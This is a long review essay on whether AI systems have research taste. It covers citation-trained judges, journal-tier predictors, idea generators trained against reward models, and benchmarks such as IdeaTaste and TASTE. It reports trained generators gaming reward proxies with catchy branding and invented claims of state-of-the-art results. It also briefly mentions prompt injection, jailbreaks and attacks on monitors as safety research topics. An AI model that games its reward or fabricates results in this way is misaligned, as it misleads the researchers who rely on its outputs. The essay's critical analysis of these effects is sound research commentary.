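Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives a more favourable account of the same data, describing the system as noticeably better than random. That seems fair, since committees choosing at random would have agreed on only about 23.5% of the accepted papers. But agreement doesn't prove good judgement, because, as Cortes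 and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that some disagreement may be useful because it stops a field from always rejecting the same kind of paper.

### Learning from journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on editors' decisions instead of citations. They object to training on citations because citations take years to arrive, depend partly on the journal and the authors' connections, and aren't available when reviewers decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

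The researchers sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. A program turned each article into a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing, with no methods, results, authors or journal. For each field, the researchers trained models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches to predict the tier, then tested them on articles published after June 2025. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

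In management they also recruited people to do the same task:

| Predicting the journal tier of a management article | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading general models | 31.1% |
| Average editor or editorial board member | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The comparison with the majority vote is imperfect, since each pitch had only about three expert ratings and ties excluded 31 of the 120 pitches, but the gap is large. The general models tended to rate pitches too highly, and six of the eleven never put one in the lowest tier.

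The trained models were also more confident when they were right. The 10% of predictions they were most confident about were 94.6% accurate on average across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers.

These models avoid two of Scientific Judge's weaknesses, because they learn from choices editors made before the field reacted and are not given the results. But each article gets its label from its journal, so a dull article in a leading journal counts as exceptional. In fields other than management, Gong and colleagues also checked their tiers against citation statistics, so citations still had some influence on the labels.

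It is also unclear how much the models learned to recognise good ideas and how much they learned each journal's preferred subjects and style. Gong and colleagues argue that journal preferences don't explain the results, because general models were probably trained on text about journal prestige and still score close to chance. This is weak evidence, because training on thousands of labelled pitches could teach a model those preferences. The management model that transferred best averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields and 55.0% in its own, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to management. Leaving whole journals out of the training data would help separate the two explanations.

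Standards also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles also predicted the top tier about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues attribute this to leading journals becoming harder to get into. They also acknowledge that their models may reproduce editors' bias towards dominant theories and small advances.

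### From judging ideas to proposing them

A model that compares ideas can also serve as a *reward model*, whose scores are used to train another model. Tong and colleagues used the smaller Scientific Judge this way to train Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up.

Scoring one idea by itself is difficult, so they had the judge hold a tournament. For each starting paper, Scientific Thinker writes a group of G ideas and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is its win rate:

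reward = number of wins / (G − 1)

The real training used eight ideas at a time. With four ideas there are six comparisons, which might turn out like this:

| Idea | Beats | Reward | Reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | C and D | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The adjustment subtracts the group's average reward of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.37 here. Training then makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. The average is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Four worthless ideas would therefore receive the same set of rewards as four brilliant ones, including a 1 for the best idea.

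Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Thinker by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote between its ideas and those of the same model before training. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. The 4-billion-parameter version won 76.5% and 76.0%, respectively.

Most of this gain didn't depend on the citation data. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the reward model instead of one trained on citations, the larger generator still won 73.0% of contests, and 70.5% with the newer papers. They also tested Scientific Thinker against the three voting models. It won 61.0% of contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

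Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The voting models were asked which of two papers would have more citations, the same question used to train the reward model. The 81.5% therefore measures how well Scientific Thinker learned to write abstracts that language models predict will be cited. Tong and colleagues checked the voters on their test pairs of real papers, and the majority was right 84.4% of the time. But the claims in a real abstract usually have experiments behind them, whereas a generator can make up any results. One of Scientific Thinker's abstracts reports successful tests of MarketFlow, a financial reasoning system that nobody had built. The untrained model also invented results, so this problem did not begin with the training.

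The starting papers for both training and testing were all highly cited and published in 2025. This steers the generator towards subjects that many researchers already work on, regardless of the quality of the follow-ups.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) notes that this can happen in several ways, including selection, intervention and deliberate gaming.

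Selection is the mildest use of a proxy. Suppose a judge's score for an idea is the sum of its value and its appeal (how attractive its topic and wording are), and that the two are unrelated and vary by the same amount. If a funder picks the highest-scoring of 100 ideas, the expected value of that idea is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 if the funder could see value directly. Selecting by score loses some of the benefit of selecting by value, but it is much better than picking at random.

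Training a generator is an intervention, because it changes the ideas themselves. Making an idea more valuable usually takes insight or evidence, while making it more appealing may take only a fashionable topic, a catchy acronym and a claim of record-breaking results. If training raises the ideas' appeal by two standard deviations without changing their value, the scores rise as much as they would for a real improvement. The ideas' counterfactual value may even fall if the appealing topics are the crowded ones.

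People can knowingly game a measure. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) presents a score meant to distinguish between citations from inside and outside a researcher's own network. The paper also predicts how researchers would cheat if anyone used the score to evaluate them, for example by asking strangers for citations or publishing under several versions of their name.

The evidence on how far this happened to Scientific Thinker is mixed. Three models that had no part in its training preferred its ideas, so it did more than exploit the quirks of one small judge. However, their preferences would not reveal a weakness that all language models share in guessing citations. Gemini 3 Pro, explaining one of its votes for Scientific Thinker, described the winning idea as "better-branded".

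In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue that Tong and colleagues' method is sensitive to surface cues such as the popularity of a topic and the phrasing of results. They tried to fix this by training a reward model on research goals and ideas for reaching them, with the results removed. The model sorted ideas into five levels of citations per year and was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

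They then trained a generator against this reward model and used language models to judge whether its ideas were impactful compared with what researchers had done. By majority vote, the share of impactful ideas rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. Every evaluator rated more ideas as impactful after training, but GPT-5.1 put the trained generator's share at 19.9% and GPT-4.1 put it at 81.8%, so the 51.7% has little meaning by itself.

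One of their published examples also looks like a case of Goodhart's law. The goal was to stop people from fooling face-recognition systems with photos or masks. The untrained model described a plausible but generic system, while the trained model named its system MAViT and added several more acronyms. The trained model's description also claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run the system and results had been removed from the training data.

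*TIGER* (2026), which trains generators to match the taste of individual researchers, includes two steps that should make hype less rewarding. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. Another model deducts points if the idea repackages existing work or would be of little use even if it succeeded. An idea can still benefit from a fashionable topic, because the rewriting doesn't change the topic.

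Tong and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They accept that citations are imperfect feedback and can miss slow-starting work, that their controls cannot remove every bias, and that taste may also include judging whether an experiment is feasible. They also note that their evaluation relies on language models, and they propose carrying out some of the ideas in future work. Even a few dozen experiments would provide a kind of evidence that more votes from language models cannot.

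## Comparing AI proposals with what researchers published next

Another way to assess AI-generated ideas is to compare them with what researchers later published. A model reads the literature up to some date and writes proposals, and an evaluator checks how many resemble later papers. This tests how well the model predicts a field's choices, so a good idea that nobody pursued looks like a failure, much as it does in citation data. But the proposals that match no later paper are still interesting, because some could be good ideas that researchers overlooked.

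In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers published next, then asked experts to review some that matched and some that didn't.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers four areas of AI research: machine learning systems (making models cheaper to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will respond to actions) and automated research. For each area, Zhong and colleagues collected between 30,000 and 95,000 papers from 2025 or earlier for the AI to search, and between 1,136 and 5,188 papers from January to August 2026 to compare with the AI's proposals.

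The proposals came from agents, which here means language models working in steps with a search tool. Each agent had up to 20 steps to search the older papers, read abstracts and write one proposal, and it could cite only papers it had found. There were four ways of briefing the agents:

| Briefing | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| Free | A definition of the area |
| Topic | The definition and an assigned topic, within which it chose its own problem |
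| Landscape | The definition and lists of the most common tasks, methods and pairings in 2025 papers, with the share of papers on each |
| Frontier | The definition, an assigned topic and access to proposals that earlier agents had written |

Zhong and colleagues tested six models and generated 300 proposals for every combination of model, briefing and area, plus many more for additional checks.

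For citation matching, they measured how much two reference lists overlap. If a proposal cites papers A, B, C and D and a 2026 paper cites C, D and E, the lists share two of five papers, an overlap of 0.4. They found each proposal's highest overlap with any 2026 paper and averaged these to get a, then found each 2026 paper's highest overlap with any proposal and averaged those to get b. The score is 2ab / (a + b), which is low when either average is low. Suppose all the proposals cite the same narrow area of the literature, and a is 0.4 but b is 0.02. The score is then about 0.04, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.21.

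For idea matching, a language model summarised every abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decided, heading by heading, whether any of them agreed with it. Rarer agreements count for more. If a share p of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper on some heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂(p). In automated research this gives:

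| Heading | 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 2.39 |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 1.38 |
| Approach | 4.5% | 4.48 |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 5.06 |

The type of contribution has a weight close to zero because papers so often share the same type. A 2026 paper whose problem and motivation appear in the proposals scores (2.39 + 1.38) / 13.31, or about 28%. If its approach also appears, it scores 62%. The idea-matching score is the average of these scores over all the 2026 papers in the area.

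### How much the agents anticipated

Researchers also differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with each other to set a human level. This level was 16% to 21% for citations and 11% to 14% for ideas. The AI proposals averaged about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No combination of model, briefing and area reached half the human level on either measure. In absolute terms, the proposals covered about 2% of the weighted content of the 2026 papers, compared with about 12% for other human papers.

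The human level is a demanding standard because human authors could read other 2026 papers as they came out, and the agents could not. There were also more human papers than proposals in each comparison. But when Zhong and colleagues generated up to 17 times as many proposals, to equal the number of papers, matching rose only slightly and stayed well below the human level.

More information about the field didn't help much either. The Landscape briefing described researchers' work most fully, yet it had the lowest citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons. Four of the models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the later papers, but this probably didn't inflate the scores, because the two older models matched more ideas.

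Zhong and colleagues report results by heading for two models. Averaging these over all areas and briefings gives the share of 2026 papers matched on each:

| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Both models matched problems and motivations far more often than approaches and plans. So did the human papers, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a problem into a concrete approach. That conclusion fits DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reached 8% of the human level on problems, 5% on approaches and 1% on plans. It fits Llama 4 Scout less well, because that model reached roughly a quarter to a third of the human level on all four headings.

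Their study of research directions further supports the conclusion. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the Frontier briefing covered over 90% of both the tasks researchers worked on and the methods they used, counting common ones more heavily. But it covered only about half of the pairings of task and method. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *ForeSci*, where agents given 500 forward-looking decisions about AI research sometimes cited relevant evidence but still made wrong predictions.

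A proposal that differs from the published approach isn't necessarily worse. The 2026 paper *ReMoE* studied models that contain many "experts", only a few of which fit in fast memory, so the computer keeps fetching others from slow storage. The researchers retrained the part of the model that selects experts to reuse recent ones more often. One proposal from the model Qwen3.8-27B was much the same. Another left the network unchanged and used the topic of the user's prompt to guess which experts to load in advance. The benchmark gives only the first proposal credit for its approach, although the second might work just as well.

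### The blind review

Eleven people with experience of reviewing papers assessed 192 documents without knowing which ones AI had written. The documents were 48 proposals that matched a 2026 paper, the 48 papers they matched, 48 proposals with no match and 48 papers that no proposal matched. Reviewers saw a title, an abstract and a summary under the five headings, and each document received two reviews. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

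| | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Gap | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 50.0 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 49.7 | 36.5 | 13.2 |
| Presentation | 60.4 | 58.7 | 1.7 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 6.9 |
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 8.0 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 8.3 | 76.3 | 61.5 | 14.8 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 72.4 | 46.6 | 25.8 |
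| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 10.8 | 49.0 | 37.9 | 11.0 |

Reviewers rated expected success by choosing one of five probability bands, which are 25 points apart on this scale. The 26-point gap for unmatched proposals is therefore about one band, such as the difference between a 50–70% chance of success and a 30–50% chance.

The unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower than the matched ones on expected success and 4.7 points lower on feasibility. If they had contained many good ideas that researchers had missed, they should have scored at least as well, so these results count against assuming that unusual AI ideas are overlooked opportunities. The unmatched proposals also don't seem to have been repeats of earlier work. In a separate check on automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals repeated the older literature less than the 2026 papers did.

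The gaps between proposals and papers probably overstate how much worse the proposals were. Abstracts of finished papers often report results, which a proposal can only predict. The abstract of *ReMoE*, for instance, reports that the method sped up a real system, which is a good reason to expect success. The blinding was also far from perfect. Reviewers correctly guessed that AI had written the proposal in 86% of reviews of AI proposals, and wrongly guessed AI in 39% of reviews of human papers. A reviewer who suspects AI may mark a document down.

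Neither problem affects the comparison between the two groups of proposals, since both lacked results and reviewers identified the same share of each as AI. The 7.6-point difference is therefore more informative than the 26-point gap, but also much less certain. Zhong and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages. As a rough calculation, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and all the reviews are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which makes it just large enough to be unlikely by chance. But two reviews of the same proposal will tend to agree, so the evidence is weaker than it would be under that assumption of independence. The overall ratings of the two groups differed by only 1.3 points.

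The sorting of proposals into matched and unmatched was also imperfect. Some matched proposals shared only a problem with their paper. When three people checked the language model's decisions on 40 pairs of summaries, the model agreed with the majority 87.5% of the time on problems and approaches, but only 70% on motivations.

### The best match had the worst reviews

Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched more human ideas than any other model's but got the lowest ratings. With the Free briefing, they covered an average of 3.8% of the weighted content of the 2026 papers, compared with 1.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Reviewers rated Llama 4 Scout's proposals 22.5 overall, compared with 46.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 49.5 for the human papers. On soundness, Llama 4 Scout's proposals scored 13.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scored 51.0, slightly higher than the human papers.

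Choosing a model by its idea-matching score would therefore have meant choosing the one whose proposals the experts liked least. This may be because Llama 4 Scout matched most often on motivations, and a vaguely stated motivation agrees with many papers. Zhong and colleagues say that high matching doesn't imply high quality, nor low matching low quality. They use "research taste" to mean anticipating what a community will choose, which is closer to forecasting popularity than to judging what is worth doing.

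Whether a proposal matched a paper may still be some evidence of its quality when the proposals come from similar models, but it is a poor way to compare models.

### Could the unmatched proposals include a few excellent ones?

Forty-eight proposals are too few to rule out rare successes. If one unmatched proposal in 100 were excellent, a random sample of 48 would have a 62% chance of containing none, although tens of thousands of proposals would contain hundreds. Even if the sample did include one, raising its expected-success score from 47 to 100 would lift the group's average by only about one point.

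Those hundreds of excellent ideas would be useful only if someone could find them among the other 99%. A quick, reliable test could make the search worthwhile, for example when a program can try thousands of small changes to some code. But if each test takes a researcher three months, testing a random selection of unmatched proposals would be a very poor use of time.

The reviewers might also have failed to recognise an excellent idea. They came from the same research community that wrote the 2026 papers, and may have shared its assumptions about which approaches work. Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred hypotheses close to their own, which is one reason to worry about this.

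*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) offers some evidence on how far to trust such reviews. In the study, 43 researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each carrying out a randomly assigned idea, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, reviewers who saw the results gave the AI ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8. The scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. This shows that expected success is an unreliable guide to real success. But the reviewers overrated the AI ideas, so the results don't support the hope that experts systematically underrate them.

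The results also may not apply to better models. None of the six that Zhong and colleagues tested was among the strongest available in late 2026, and several were small, cheap versions.

### Other tests against later papers

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. They gave each model the papers that a real paper had cited and asked for five guesses at that paper's idea. Across 643 papers in machine learning, astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics, the best single model's guesses matched the real idea 13.3% of the time. When four models reviewed one another's guesses and chose the best five of 20 through a tournament, the rate rose to 36.0%. It was still 31.1% for papers that appeared after all the models' training data ended.

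This suggests that good selection can help a lot, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that generating more proposals did not. But Chen and colleagues' task is much easier, because a paper's reference list reveals a lot about what its authors were trying to do. They also chose the four models based on the models' results on the same papers, which may have slightly inflated the combined system's score.

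*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task in a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers. A model reads the most important references of a future paper and writes its title and abstract. Another model then scores how similar these are to the real ones, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 scored 5.64, or 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature. One of the references, submitted unchanged, scored 4.31, and much of the similarity therefore came from being about the right subject. Telling GPT-5 how many citations the paper would receive lowered its score to 5.37.

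Resembling a later paper is a yes-or-no matter in some of these tests, but Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, also took account of how well the later paper did. An idea's score depends on the most successful paper that it closely resembles:

score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a top conference accepted the paper

Jiang generated 200 ideas with the model Llama 3.3 70B, half of them after a search of papers from before June 2023, and compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea that resembled no later paper scored zero. Of the ideas that drew on the literature, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others, and their average score was 2.5 times as high. A language model rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10).

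Among the ideas that drew on the literature, those that the language model rated as more novel had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang takes this to mean that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, and gives examples of grand, vague proposals that got high ratings and matched nothing. Jiang may be right, but the score would penalise novelty even if the ratings were perfect, because an idea so original that nobody published it within 30 months gets zero. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias". Another problem is that the model's training data ran until December 2023, so it may include six months of the papers that the model was supposed to anticipate.

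Researchers can estimate an idea's impact without waiting for a matching paper by looking at the citations of the papers closest to it in subject. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses this method and reports an average impact score of 0.387 for AI ideas, compared with 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same earlier work. However, the method's estimates for real papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with their actual citations, so it is a poor guide to the impact of any one unusual idea.

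*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a proposal's similarity to later papers is related to its quality. The researchers trained models on proposals reconstructed from 2024 machine-learning papers, then tested how closely the models' proposals resembled papers from 2025. Training raised the best model's similarity score from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students with reviewing experience also preferred its proposals to those of the untrained model. Its proposals won 25 comparisons against proposals reconstructed from real papers, lost 25 and tied 10.

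So better matching came with better reviews here, unlike with Llama 4 Scout. This may be partly because the training also taught the model to reason through a proposal step by step, which could improve both. Wang and colleagues went further than most by having a coding agent carry out two of the high-scoring proposals, with a little human help. Both outperformed the methods they were compared with, and one raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17%. Wang and colleagues did not have the agent carry out any low-scoring proposals, so it is unclear whether resembling later papers contributed to the success.

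## Testing whether models agree with experienced researchers

Comparing AI proposals with later papers means waiting for the papers. A quicker test is to show models and experienced researchers the same proposals and see whether they prefer the same ones. Baig and colleagues built such a test, called TASTE, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. TASTE covers AI safety, the study of how to stop AI systems from causing harm.

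They relied on human judgement because many questions in AI safety have no answer to check against. Some research forecasts the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet. Other research tries to detect whether a model is deceiving people, and Baig and colleagues point out that this depends on working out what the model believes and intends.

Human taste may matter less where progress is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measure these faults. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The agents did no better when they started with the researchers' ideas.

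### How the proposals became a benchmark

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and wrote questions that might have led to them. One question was what research would help, given that defences against prompt injection scored well on benchmarks but failed against new kinds of attack in real use. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page.

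The final set had 45 questions. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each, and a mostly automated process cut these to three per question, or 135 in total, favouring proposals that resembled the 93 human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this raised the proposals' quality but made them less novel, so the benchmark probably contains few ideas that would surprise raters. Their instructions to Claude also ruled out most interpretability research.

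Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. For each question, four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading, scoring and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal.

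A pair of proposals became a test item only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten items, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 items covering 50 proposals.

To estimate how well people would do on the test, Baig and colleagues used the scores of the two researchers who had discussed the same question in the other pair. These scores agreed with the correct answers 77% of the time. The estimate is 83% for the 50 comparisons in which another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% without the four most common proposals.

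### Most models did no better than guessing

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experienced researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

With 92 comparisons, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored 60% or more. Fable 5's lead is weak evidence of ability by itself. But its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose similarly, from 46% to 58%, in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. These gains suggest that it has some real ability.

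Kimi K3 reached 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' ratings. Baig and colleagues did not use this as their main result because models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The newest model they tested came out in July 2026, and no one seems to have published scores for later models. A newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (2026), compares AI systems with human experts on taste in experimental research.

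Models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well the proposals answered the question. The instructions for both researchers and models were to judge the proposals themselves instead. Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question comparisons by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 of these comparisons. Some models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 points.

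The models also seem to have undervalued novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but little relationship with the models' own preferences. For a simple yes-or-no rating, a correlation of 0.4 would mean matching the researchers about 70% of the time. A model might therefore have beaten Fable 5 just by picking the proposal it considered more novel. This pattern comes from the same 92 comparisons, so it would need checking on other proposals.

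Some readers objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Nobody has tested whether models would do as well as the researchers if they could debate each other. Another reader thought that ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion, and that the models should have been able to search the web.

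Another worry was that AI companies could use the benchmark to improve models' research taste in general, which would speed up the development of more powerful AI. The benchmark's creator doubted that getting better at one hard-to-check task helps much with others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did. But this could change, and the creator acknowledged the risk.

An earlier trial gives some idea of how AI proposals fare outside a benchmark. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two into a real selection meeting for the fellowship, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One proposed changing the format of a model's written reasoning, for instance by having the model break a question into parts, to see whether the reasoning then more faithfully reflected how the model reached its answer. It came last of all the proposals. The other, on attacks against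 monitoring systems, came 37th out of 74.

### What filtering for agreement leaves out

Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than if they had tossed coins. These figures are for proposals that answered the same question, and they compare each researcher with the two in the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
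|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Averaging the scores of two discussion partners gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than cancel out random errors.

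The filter removed most of the data. Of the 285 comparisons available after discussion, 20% involved strong confidence, and only 6% also had a gap of two points. After filtering, three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 correct answers, and one of them supplied 38. Matching "experienced researchers" on this benchmark therefore largely means matching three confident ones. In 16 of the comparisons, most of the available scores from other researchers favoured the opposite answer.

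Whether this is a loss depends on why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About 37% came from problems such as misreadings, unclear text or unfamiliarity with earlier work. Removing those cases improves the labels. But in 23% of cases the researchers expected different results, for example because they disagreed about how widely a technique would work. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

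In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a proposal related to evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking, the first researcher rated the two proposals equally, while the second still slightly preferred the one related to lying. Neither had misunderstood anything, and more discussion would probably not have helped them agree.

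Expert disagreement about what an experiment will show can be a good reason to run it. In information theory, a yes-or-no result that seems 50% likely is expected to provide 1 bit of information, while one that seems 90% likely is expected to provide only 0.47 bits. Filtering for agreement will tend to remove the experiments with the most uncertain results, some of which may be important.

There is no direct evidence that they are. Nobody has carried out the proposals, and experts may also disagree about an idea because only half of them have spotted its fatal flaw. Carrying out a random sample of disputed and undisputed proposals would help settle the question.

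The filter makes sense for a test, because a label that other experts support only half the time can't show whether a model has good judgement. Training a model only on the filtered answers is more worrying, because it would learn nothing about the disputed cases and might become confident about them anyway. Baig and colleagues have kept the unfiltered ratings and share them with safety researchers on request, so someone could train a model to predict how expert opinion will split.

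### Choosing a paper's next direction

Some researchers study models' disagreements with experts instead of treating them as mistakes. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the goal and main results of a machine-learning project and asked which of two directions the project should take next. The project's researchers had recommended one of the directions in their paper. The other came from a similar paper, and a language model had checked that it was plausible and different from the first. The test had 80 such choices, from 19 papers.

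As in the tests of Scientific Judge, an answer counted as a preference only if the model chose the same option in both orders, so random guessing would match the researchers 25% of the time.

| | Chose the researchers' direction both times | Chose the alternative both times | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
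| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The other four models matched the researchers between 50.0% and 62.5% of the time. All eight did better than guessing, but beating chance doesn't require much research taste. In 80% of the choices, the researchers' direction was also the one whose wording was closer to the project description, so a program that always picked the closer text would have beaten every model.

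When the models disagreed with the researchers, it was often about the same projects. At least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative in 24 of the 80 choices. If the models had disagreed independently of one another, this would have happened about 11 times. All eight preferred the alternative in three choices.

These preferences were fairly stable. The models kept between 67% and 81% of them when Trehan and Chopra reworded the instructions in three ways, and 73% when asked to predict what the researchers would choose. In many of the cases where the models disagreed with the researchers about what was best, they therefore also failed to predict the researchers' choice.

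Trehan and Chopra nevertheless report "author alignment" instead of accuracy and don't call the disagreements errors, because the researchers' recommendation is only their preference and the alternative, a real suggestion from a related paper, might be better. For example, one project had trained a system to propose and run research ideas. Training raised the average result but not the best one, and the system drifted towards simple ideas. The researchers recommended making it better at carrying out complex ideas, and the model GPT-OSS 120B chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 chose changing what the training rewarded. Both options are sensible, and choosing between them would require trying them.

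Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. So a preference that several models share doesn't necessarily mean the researchers missed something.

People disagreed with the researchers too. In a small pilot, ten participants chose the researchers' direction in 61% of their 95 answers. They saw each choice in only one order. Scored the same way, most models would have been close to the participants, with scores between 55% and 76% on the full set. However, the participants answered only 23 of the questions, and they were not leading experts, since six of the ten had no degree beyond a bachelor's.

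### Learning one researcher's taste

If experts disagree for good reasons, a model can learn from one of them at a time instead of averaging them together. *TIGER*, which trains idea generators for individual researchers, does this with a separate reward model for each person. Two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, written in response to 400 real research requests. Each reward model learned from one rater and then predicted which of two ideas a rater would prefer:

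| Reward model learned from | Accuracy for student 1 | Accuracy for student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Student 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each student's own reward model was the most accurate, but the other student's was nearly as good, so most of what the models learned was common to both students. The language models were much poorer substitutes for either student, though this may be partly because the students' reward models were also given the literature on each request.

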